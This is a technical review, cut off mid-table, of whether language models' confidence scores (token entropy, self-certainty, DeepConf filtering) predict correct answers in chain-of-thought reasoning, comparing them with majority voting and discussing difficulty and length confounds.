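# Does a Language Model's Confidence Track Correctness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?

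## What does it mean for a model to be confident in its reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software samples one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, and a trace is one complete chain of thought with its final answer. Because sampling involves chance, a model given the same problem twice will usually produce different traces, and sometimes different answers.

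The model produces these probabilities as it generates text, so obtaining them requires neither knowing the right answer nor training a second model to judge the first. Several recent methods therefore use them to measure confidence, some to choose among sampled answers and others as a reward in training. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, state the premise behind all of these methods, which is that a higher score counts as evidence that the output is correct. Testing this premise requires defining the score, and the literature has quite a few definitions, which do not always agree.

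### Scoring a single token

The most familiar measure is token entropy. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and $p(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at some position, then

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p(j)\log p(j).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. Low entropy means that few tokens are likely.

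Entropy describes the whole distribution, whereas average log-probability looks only at the tokens that came up. For a trace of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ written in response to a prompt $x$, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, give it as

$$\text{AvgLogP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad \text{Perplexity} = \exp(-\text{AvgLogP}).$$

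Perplexity carries the same information as mean log-probability, on another scale. A trace whose tokens all had probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens all had probability 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.11. Entropy is the expected value of $-\log p$ for a token drawn from the distribution, so it is closely related to log-probability, but the two diverge when the sampled token is an unlikely one.

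Kang and colleagues proposed a third measure, self-certainty. It gives the distance between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token has probability $1/V$. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j)\big).$$

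Higher self-certainty means the model is more confident. Entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, since $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log V - H$, but self-certainty reverses the order of the two distributions, using $\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also draws this contrast. The order changes which tokens matter. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so tokens that the model would almost never write contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so these unlikely tokens can make up most of the score.

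Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, cut the sum off after the $k$ most likely tokens and call the result token confidence:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k}\log p(j).$$

A high value of this top-$k$ quantity means that the runner-up tokens have low probabilities, as they do in a peaked distribution. Fu and colleagues also use "self-certainty" for the average of this quantity over a trace, and Zhou and colleagues use it for their own top-20 version, so the term can refer to different quantities in the two papers. Zhou and colleagues tested two further scores, the logarithm of the largest probability and the "logit gap", which is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and a lower-ranked one (the twentieth, in their main comparison).

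An example with a four-token vocabulary shows how far these measures can diverge. In the first distribution below, one token has a 90% probability. In the second, two tokens split nearly all the probability, and the other two are practically impossible.

| Measure | (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | (0.5, 0.4999, 0.00005, 0.00005) | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.43 | 0.69 | first |
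| Log of largest probability | −0.11 | −0.69 | first |
| Token confidence, k = 2 | 1.55 | 0.69 | first |
| Token confidence, k = 4 | 2.63 | 5.30 | second |
| Self-certainty | 1.24 | 3.91 | second |
| Logit gap, first to fourth token | 3.81 | 9.21 | second |

Self-certainty here is the average of $-\log p$ over the four tokens, minus $\log 4$ (1.39). For the first distribution that is (0.11 + 3.00 + 3.51 + 3.91)/4 − 1.39, or 1.24. For the second it is (0.69 + 0.69 + 9.90 + 9.90)/4 − 1.39, or 3.91. More than nine-tenths of the second sum comes from the two near-impossible tokens. As a result, self-certainty is about three times as high for a near-even split between two tokens as for a distribution that gives one token 90%. For token confidence, which distribution scores higher depends on $k$.

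Both verdicts are reasonable. In the second case, the model has ruled out half the vocabulary but gives the remaining two tokens equal probability. If those tokens are "so" and "thus", the reasoning will probably go to the same place either way, but if they are a plus and a minus sign, it won't. None of the six measures can distinguish these cases. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes minimising entropy as functionally similar to maximising the KL divergence from uniform. That is roughly right, but the two have different end points. Entropy reaches its minimum only when a single token is left, whereas self-certainty grows without bound as any one token's probability approaches zero, even if two others stay tied.

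### From tokens to a trace

A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and most methods reduce it to one number by averaging:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the entropy, self-certainty or token confidence at position $i$. The mean is easy to compute and easy to dilute. Take a trace of 10,000 tokens with an entropy of 0.2 nats everywhere except for one passage of 100 tokens, where it is 2 nats. The passage is ten times as uncertain as the rest and may contain the step that decides the answer, yet it moves the trace average only from 0.2 to 0.218.

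Fu and colleagues designed several local scores to address this problem. Group confidence is the mean token confidence in a sliding window of, for example, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They then average the lowest tenth of these window scores ("bottom 10% group confidence") or take the single lowest ("lowest group confidence"). Tail confidence is the mean token confidence over a fixed number of tokens at the end of the trace, such as the last 2,048.

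Some methods add up the token log-probabilities without dividing by length. The sum can only fall as the trace gets longer, so these methods favor short traces regardless of their quality. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a "response probability", the $n$th root of the product of the token probabilities, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This equals one divided by the perplexity.

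None of these numbers is the chance that the answer is right. A trace of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of roughly $2 \times 10^{-46}$, but its answer may still be almost certainly correct, because a vast number of differently worded traces lead to the same answer. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the log-probability of a completion nor its token entropy is a probability of correctness unless something else ties it to correctness.

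### Asking the model, and counting its answers

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. The model can give this stated confidence in words or as a number, for instance between 0 and 100, either with its answer or after it. A hybrid method called P(True) prompts the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, then uses the probability the model assigns to the token "1" as the score, instead of the rating itself.

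Stated confidence and token probabilities can behave differently. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to commit to it or reply "I don't know". Across four models working without extended reasoning, the stated rating predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities of the answer options predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. One model, Gemma 4 31B, gave a rating of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test set, so its ratings were almost useless for ranking its answers. The probabilities in this comparison were for a single multiple-choice letter, though, which is much simpler than an average over a long reasoning trace. It is also unsettled which kind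 of confidence is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons that reached different conclusions and shows that which signal looks better can depend on the way of measuring, even when the answers stay the same.

Agreement among samples needs neither a question about confidence nor access to the probabilities. The user samples $N$ traces for one problem and extracts the answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common one:

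$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

The winning answer needs only more votes than any other, so "plurality" would be more precise. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score. All traces with the same answer share this score, whereas their self-certainty can differ. Computing the score requires $N$ full traces, and it works only where it is easy to tell whether answers match.

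Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. A natural fix is to give each trace a weight that depends on its confidence and add up the weights behind each answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate the possible gain for a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. Plain voting needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while a vote in which correct traces count double needs fewer than ten. But Zhou and colleagues give an example in which weighted voting fails even though the score ranks the correct trace above all the wrong ones. Four of five traces share a wrong answer and score 1 each, and the fifth is right and scores 2, so the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2. The accuracy of a voting method is therefore a poor guide to how much information its confidence score contains.

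### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with two predictors that are each right on 65% of a set of problems. One reports 65% confidence and the other 99%, so their calibration errors are 0 and 0.34. Any measure based on ranking rates them equally. If each reports the same confidence for every problem, neither predictor's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

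For scores computed from tokens, discrimination is usually the only property researchers can check directly. A self-certainty of 3.91 is not a percentage, so they can't compare it with how often the model is correct until they fit a conversion from scores to probabilities. They can check whether the score ranks correct traces above incorrect ones without that conversion.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives its most useful form:

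$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-),$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a random correct answer and $S^-$ that of a random wrong one. Suppose two correct traces score 16 and 14, and three wrong ones score 15, 13 and 12. There are six pairs, the correct trace has the higher score in five of them, and the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no information, and only a value of 1 would let a high score prove an answer correct. Below 0.5, wrong traces tend to look more confident than right ones. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses the term "inverse calibration" for that case, although it is discrimination that has gone into reverse.

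AUROC depends heavily on which pairs of traces are compared. Zhou and colleagues imagine two problems with ten traces each. On the first, nine traces are right and all ten score 1. On the second, one trace is right and all ten score 0. Pooling the twenty traces gives 100 pairs of a right trace with a wrong one. The right trace scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18 and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.9, counting each tie as half. Within either problem every pair is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The score separates the easy problem from the hard one but doesn't help distinguish right traces from wrong ones on the same problem.

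Within-problem AUROC removes this effect by comparing only traces for the same problem. Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for each problem that has at least one right and one wrong trace, then average over problems. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, average in the same way because a weighted vote only compares traces for one problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead give equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong trace for the same problem, so problems with more pairs count more. With 30 traces per problem, a problem that the model solves in 15 of them contributes 225 pairs, and one that it solves once contributes 29.

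Even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every easy answer 0.95 and every hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all answers to a question the same score. Taubenfeld and colleagues found something close to this across nine models and four datasets. After rescaling, a yes-or-no stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of four methods, 0.005, but it scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 52.2% of within-question pairs. P(True) had a calibration error six times as large, yet it scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs and was the most useful of the four for weighting votes.

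### Confidence as a reward

Training raises the same issue as voting. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several traces for a problem, a checker compares each answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and an update makes the successful traces more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of a group of traces for the same problem into relative ones:

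$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO makes traces that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. An intrinsic reward replaces the checker's score with one computed from the model itself. He et al. divide these rewards into certainty-based ones, such as self-certainty or negative token entropy, and ensemble-based ones, which typically reward a trace for agreeing with the majority answer. Zhao et al. use self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, any part of the confidence score shared by all traces for a problem cancels out. A score that reflected only the problem's difficulty would therefore give the training no correct signal, so the relevant property is again within-problem discrimination.

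*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as its reward and justifies this choice by the strong correlation between accuracy and confidence over the course of training. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate regardless of how they are related, and the correlation can't be used to tell which of two traces for the same problem is correct.

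The idea is much older than reasoning models. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, considered how to train a classifier when only a few examples have labels and many do not. They proposed maximising

$$L(\theta) - \lambda H(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood of the labels that exist, $H$ is the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Lowering the entropy pushes the boundary between classes away from places where examples are dense, and into the gaps between clusters. That helps if the gaps are where the classes really divide. Grandvalet and Bengio were open about this: unlabelled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap, so the method assumes that they are well separated. On artificial data that met the assumption to varying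 degrees, it cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, against 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. They also built a case in which the clusters had nothing to do with the classes. There, tuning on the labelled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero, and the entropy term did no harm.

He et al. trace the certainty-based rewards for language models back to this work, but there are two differences. The entropy of a classifier's prediction concerns the answer itself, while the entropy of a trace is spread over thousands of tokens, many of which concern only wording. Also, tuning with labelled examples switched off the classifier's entropy term when it was misleading, but a purely intrinsic reward has no labelled examples to tune with.

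Confidence is attractive as a training signal because labels are running short where they would be most useful. Experts have to write a reference answer or a set of tests for every new RLVR problem, and much open-ended work has no single correct answer to check against. Zhao and colleagues also have in mind future models whose work people can no longer evaluate. According to Yang and colleagues, entropy minimisation is informative in such settings only if the model already puts useful probability on good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness on the tasks in question. Checking the second condition requires correct answers, which those tasks lack, so the evidence has to come from problems whose answers are known.

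## Are more confident traces more often right?

Researchers can test whether more confident traces are more often right by using problems with known answers. They sample many traces for each problem, use confidence to choose among them, and count how often the choice is right. If the choice is right more often than a randomly picked trace, confidence carries some information about correctness. Beating a majority vote over the same traces is harder, because confidence then has to add information beyond how often the traces agree on an answer.

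### Picking the most confident trace

Kang and colleagues drew 64 traces per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Meta. They dropped traces with no readable answer, then took the answer from the trace with the highest self-certainty. Their baseline was the first readable answer, which amounts to a random pick. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts the output of short Python programs.

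| Benchmark | First answer | Lowest perplexity | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 52.0% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K | 82.1% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 50.4% |

On all three benchmarks, choosing the most self-certain trace is more accurate than choosing one at random but less accurate than taking a majority vote. On MATH, its accuracy is about halfway between the two. It rises from 54.6% with 8 traces to 56.7% with 64, while the accuracy of choosing by perplexity falls slightly, from 53.3% to 52.0%. The three methods rank in the same order for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes long chains of thought. In a single run on mid-difficulty MATH problems, the first answer was right 81.4% of the time, the most self-certain trace 84.1% and the majority answer 87.6%.

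Picking one trace is most useful where voting is impossible, as in code generation, where two correct programs rarely match line for line. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Kang and colleagues found that choosing the program with the highest self-certainty was more accurate than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. They found this with both Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and accuracy grew with the number of samples.

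Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, also pick a single trace, but they score the reasoning and the answer separately:

$$\text{Score}(r,y) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid a, r, x).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $r$ is the reasoning, $y$ is the answer, and $a$ is an extra instruction, placed after the reasoning, to output the final answer. Without $a$, the probability of the answer would depend on what else the model might write at that point. The first term is a sum over tokens, so it favors short traces, but Leang and colleagues report similar results when they divide by length.

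With six traces per problem, PiCSAR beat majority voting in 19 of 21 comparisons on three reasoning models. The largest gains were on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.1% with PiCSAR and 47.8% with voting. But voting among six traces is a weak baseline on problems this hard, because when nearly every trace gives a different answer, the winner is close to arbitrary. Here voting did worse than the average single trace, which was right 49.4% of the time.

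The strength of the vote also explains why the results of Leang and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues. Both teams tested self-certainty on Llama-3.1-8B with competition problems from MATH. Kang and colleagues used eight traces, and self-certainty scored 54.6% against 58.6% for the vote. Leang and colleagues used six traces and a 500-problem subset, and self-certainty scored 51.0% against 46.3% for the vote. The two self-certainty scores differ by less than 4 points, while the two vote scores differ by about 12.

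Leang and colleagues also tested this without voting, by ranking the six traces for each problem by PiCSAR score and measuring accuracy at different ranks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top trace was right 53.3% of the time, the third 48.8% and the last 44.2%. Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this gap, because every problem contributes a trace at each rank. Trace length might explain it, since the last-ranked traces averaged 65 sentences and the top-ranked ones 16.

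Within-problem AUROC measures the same thing more directly. Iwase and colleagues computed it for five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, or 20 settings in total. AUROC was above 0.5 in 12 settings for self-certainty and in 14 for tail confidence, which is the mean over the last part of the trace. The highest value for tail confidence was 0.755, but most of its values above 0.5 were below 0.7. For one model, Ministral3-14B, AUROC was below 0.5 for both scores on every benchmark, so its wrong traces tended to look more confident than its right ones. Apart from that model, more confident traces are usually somewhat more often right, even among traces for the same problem.

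### Why a useful score can lose to a vote

Suppose a model writes 100 traces for a problem. Sixty are right, and the other 40 share one wrong answer. Half of the right traces and a quarter of the wrong ones get a high confidence score, and the rest get a low one. This score has an AUROC of 0.625, well within the range that Iwase and colleagues found. Of the 40 high-scoring traces, 30 are right, so a random pick from them is right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick from all 100. A majority vote over all 100 traces always selects the right answer, by 60 to 40.

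Picking by confidence does better than voting when the majority is wrong. If only 40 traces are right, and high scores are as common among right and wrong traces as before, 20 of the 35 high-scoring traces are right. Picking one of them succeeds 57% of the time, while the vote always fails. Which method does better overall therefore depends on how often the right answer is already the most common one. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this evidently happens often enough for the vote to do better.

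Kang and colleagues combine confidence with agreement through a version of the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate's rank determines its points. They rank the $N$ traces by self-certainty and give the trace at rank $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes for its answer. With $p = 0$ every trace has one vote, which is ordinary majority voting. As $p$ grows, the result depends more and more on the most confident trace. Take five traces, of which the most confident is right and the other four share a wrong answer. At $p = 1$ the right answer loses by 5 to 10, at $p = 2$ it loses by 25 to 30, and at $p = 3$ it wins by 125 to 100.

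With 64 traces and $p = 1.2$, Borda voting reaches 64.1% on MATH, 0.7 points above the plain vote. The best gains on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O are 0.1 and 0.8 points. These gains are small, and each uses the best of four exponents for that benchmark. On CRUXEval-O the best is $p = 2$, which lowers accuracy on MATH to 60.0%, below the plain vote. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning $p$ on problems with known answers from the same task, and say a few hundred are typically enough.

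Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 256 traces per problem. Self-certainty scored 79.63% when they used it to weight votes by rank and 73.85% when they used it to pick one trace. The traces and their self-certainty values were the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from how they used those values.

Other ways of combining votes with confidence do less well. Kang and colleagues chose the answer whose traces had the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, this scored 46.9% with 8 traces and 32.9% with 64. An average ignores how many traces support an answer, so one very confident trace can beat an answer that dozens share, and larger samples contain more such traces. Adding up the self-certainty behind each answer avoids this problem but scores about the same as counting votes (63.5% against 63.4%).

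Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested weighted voting much more widely, on eight models and five benchmarks with eight traces per problem. The seven weighting methods included ones based on token entropy and log-probability. None of the 280 combinations significantly improved on majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote gave the same answer as majority voting in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

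Part of the reason is that reasoning leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On average across the benchmarks, fewer than half the traces were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and on 13.6% with it on. Weighting has the most room to help on those problems, though on some of them no trace is right. Reasoning also made the remaining errors more uniform, and a shared wrong answer is harder to outvote than several scattered ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a subset of MATH, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

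Results are similar for stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model fine-tuned to state its confidence answered each trivia question 16 times. The majority answer was right on 78.6% of the questions, the most confident answer on 77.8%, and a confidence-weighted vote on 79.1%. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 87.2%, so even the weighted vote missed an available correct answer on 8.1% of the questions.

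### Voting only among the confident

In the 100-trace example, a vote among only the high-scoring traces gives the right answer to both problems, by 30 votes to 10 on the first and 20 to 15 on the second. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, works this way.

The model first writes many traces, 512 in the main experiments. The software scores each trace's local confidence, using a measure such as tail confidence or lowest group confidence (the confidence of the trace's least confident window). It then keeps the top 10% of traces, about 51 of the 512, and holds a vote among them, weighting each trace by its score. A more cautious setting keeps the top 90%.

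Fu and colleagues focus on the weakest passages because they observed that sharp drops in confidence, along with repeated words such as "wait" and "however", often came before errors. They tested the method on four sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME24, AIME25, BRUMO25 and HMMT25) and, for three of the models, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each cell below gives the accuracy of a plain majority vote, then the accuracy of a vote among the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence.

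| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | BRUMO25 | HMMT25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 86.7 | 82.6 → 75.7 | 80.9 → 81.4 | 60.0 → 63.8 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 89.9 → 88.2 | – |
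| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

Filtering raises accuracy in 16 of the 23 settings, lowers it in six and leaves one unchanged. The average rises from 83.0% to 84.5%, but most of that gain comes from DeepSeek-8B. Across the other four models, the average gain is less than 0.4 points. Results on HMMT25 range from a gain of 14.3 points for DeepSeek-8B to a loss of 4.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B, with practically no change for Qwen3-32B. HMMT25 has only 30 problems, so the gain corresponds to about four problems and the loss to about one. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, each with fresh draws from a pool of 4,096 traces per problem. This removes most of the luck in sampling traces, but it doesn't show how the method would do on different problems.

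Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence, where the most confident traces for a problem agree on a wrong answer. In the 100-trace example, suppose 60 traces are right, but half of the wrong traces get high scores and only a quarter of the right ones do. The right answer then wins the full vote 60 to 40 but loses the filtered vote 20 to 15. This can happen on individual problems even if the score is informative on average. Iwase and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.728 for GPT-OSS-120B's tail confidence on the 2026 edition of HMMT, one of the highest values in their study.

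The size of the loss depends on which confidence score is used to filter the traces. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25, keeping the top 10% by lowest group confidence gives 92.0% accuracy, close to the plain vote's 92.9%, while keeping the top 10% by mean confidence over the whole trace gives 80.3%. For DeepSeek-8B on the same problems, the mean does as well as tail confidence (84.3% against 83.9%). Over all 23 settings, accuracy averages 84.4% with lowest group confidence, 83.9% with the mean and 84.5% with tail confidence. The two local scores, lowest group and tail, are only slightly better on average, but they avoid the mean's large loss for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25.

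The number of traces kept also matters. Fu and colleagues filtered traces by lowest group confidence and took the best result over different numbers of traces. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT25, accuracy rose from 63.4% with a plain vote to 67.3% with the top quarter of traces, but was only 64.4% with the top tenth. For Qwen3-8B on AIME25, keeping less than 90% of the traces lowered accuracy, and keeping only the top tenth lowered it most, from 82.6% with a plain vote to 77.9%. A user without the correct answers has no obvious way to tell which case applies. Keeping 90% is safer, but it improved accuracy by an average of only 0.17 points over the 20 mathematics settings.

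Almost all of DeepConf's effect comes from the filter. When Fu and colleagues kept every trace and weighted its vote by mean confidence, average accuracy was 83.0%, the same as for an unweighted vote, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 points in any setting. Weighting probably has little effect because the scores are too similar. If the traces for a problem have mean confidences between 15 and 17, for example, the most confident one counts only 1.13 times as much as the least confident. A filter gives these small differences more influence, because a trace just below the cut-off loses its whole vote.

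### Stopping weak traces early

Lowest group confidence lets the software stop generating a trace as soon as one window drops below a threshold, because the score cannot rise again as the trace gets longer. In the online version of DeepConf, the model first writes 16 complete traces for a problem. The threshold is the 90th percentile of their lowest group confidences in the aggressive setting and the 10th in the cautious one. Every later trace stops when its current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or when the total reaches 512 traces.

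In the aggressive setting, DeepSeek-8B used 78 million tokens on AIME24 instead of 355 million, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used 85% fewer tokens on AIME25, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Qwen3-32B, for example, used 56% fewer tokens on BRUMO25 but lost 0.9 points.

Confidence accounts for only part of these savings, since the method also stops sampling when the answers agree. Fu and colleagues tested a version without the agreement rule, which only cut off low-confidence traces. On AIME24, this version saved DeepSeek-8B 57% of its tokens, compared with 78% for the full method. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 30% and 67%, so more than half of its savings came from the agreement rule.

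### Repeating DeepConf elsewhere

Later papers that use DeepConf as a baseline mostly find modest gains. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a score based on how confidence changes along a trace. Its comparisons imply that DeepConf beat majority voting by an average of about 0.6 points with mean confidence and about 3.7 points with tail confidence and a top-10% filter. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applies DeepConf, with ten samples, to models that carry out tasks on websites. The best DeepConf variant completed 43.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

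Filtering fails when there are few traces. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 filtered versions of DeepConf, which kept the top 10% or 25% of traces, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. With eight traces per problem, all 24 did worse than a plain vote on both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. This is unsurprising, because a quarter of eight traces is two and a tenth is less than one, which leaves almost nothing to vote on.

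Without a filter, majority voting reached 31.6% on GSM8K, the best Borda vote 32.2%, and the best DeepConf variant 33.4%. Li and colleagues improved accuracy far more by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 raised majority voting to 41.3%.

Even so, self-certainty gave some indication of correctness in this small model, at least in mathematics. When Li and colleagues chose the most self-certain trace on GSM8K, it was right 20.1% of the time with two traces to choose from, 23.8% with four and 28.7% with eight. If self-certainty were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay flat as the number of traces grew. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was roughly flat, at 14.4%, 15.1% and 13.5%.

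## Is confidence measuring correctness, or only length and difficulty?

Models make more mistakes on hard problems, and on any one problem their wrong traces are usually longer than their correct ones. A confidence score that tracked only difficulty or only length would therefore tend to be higher for correct traces. Comparing traces for the same problem removes the effect of difficulty but not of length, so even the within-problem AUROCs of Iwase and colleagues could partly reflect trace length.

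### Difficulty

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem from Llama-3.1-8B and averaged their self-certainty at each difficulty level of MATH. The average generally fell as the problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect answers. Self-certainty therefore partly measures how hard the problem is, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces on easy problems, of which 90 are right, and 100 on hard problems, of which 20 are right. Every easy trace has a confidence of 2 and every hard trace a confidence of 1. Over all 200 traces the AUROC is 0.85, but within each group it is 0.5 because all the traces have the same confidence.

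Filtering by confidence would look just as impressive on these numbers without improving any answers. Keeping only the traces with a confidence of 2 raises accuracy from 55% to 90% because it drops every hard problem.

Real scores show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond. Self-certainty had an average AUROC of 0.797 when they pooled all the traces and 0.584 when they compared only traces for the same question. A score can have a high pooled AUROC even if it poorly separates right from wrong traces for the same question, because 99% of the pooled pairs of a right and a wrong trace came from different questions.

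They also measured how well confidence ranks questions by difficulty. Their "C-index" is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often has the higher average confidence. For self-certainty, the C-index was 0.733, compared with a within-problem AUROC of 0.615 when every question counts equally. For negative entropy, the two figures were 0.664 and 0.532. Part of this gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which count toward the C-index but not the within-problem AUROC, because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. Without those questions, the C-index for self-certainty drops to 0.661, and its lead over 0.615 is no longer statistically clear. Difficulty therefore explains a lot of the pooled result, but self-certainty's within-problem AUROC is still above chance.

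### Which signals track difficulty?

Kang and colleagues suggest using self-certainty to estimate how hard a problem is. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a range of other signals. They gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong. When studying one model's signals, they left that model out of the count so that its own mistakes could not create a correlation between its signals and difficulty.

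Two of the signals were mean token entropy and solution length. A third, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers to the same question, grouping the equivalent ones and taking the entropy of the groups' shares. The fourth, perturbation inconsistency, is the fraction of answer pairs that disagree when the problem is reworded in seven ways. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered seven versions of one multiple-choice problem with two Es, three As and two blanks. Blanks never count as a match, so 4 of the 21 pairs match and the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81.

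The table gives the average rank correlation of each signal with difficulty, first over all problems and then over only those the model solved.

| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | E2H-AMC, solved | HARP, all | HARP, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.509 | 0.398 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.481 |
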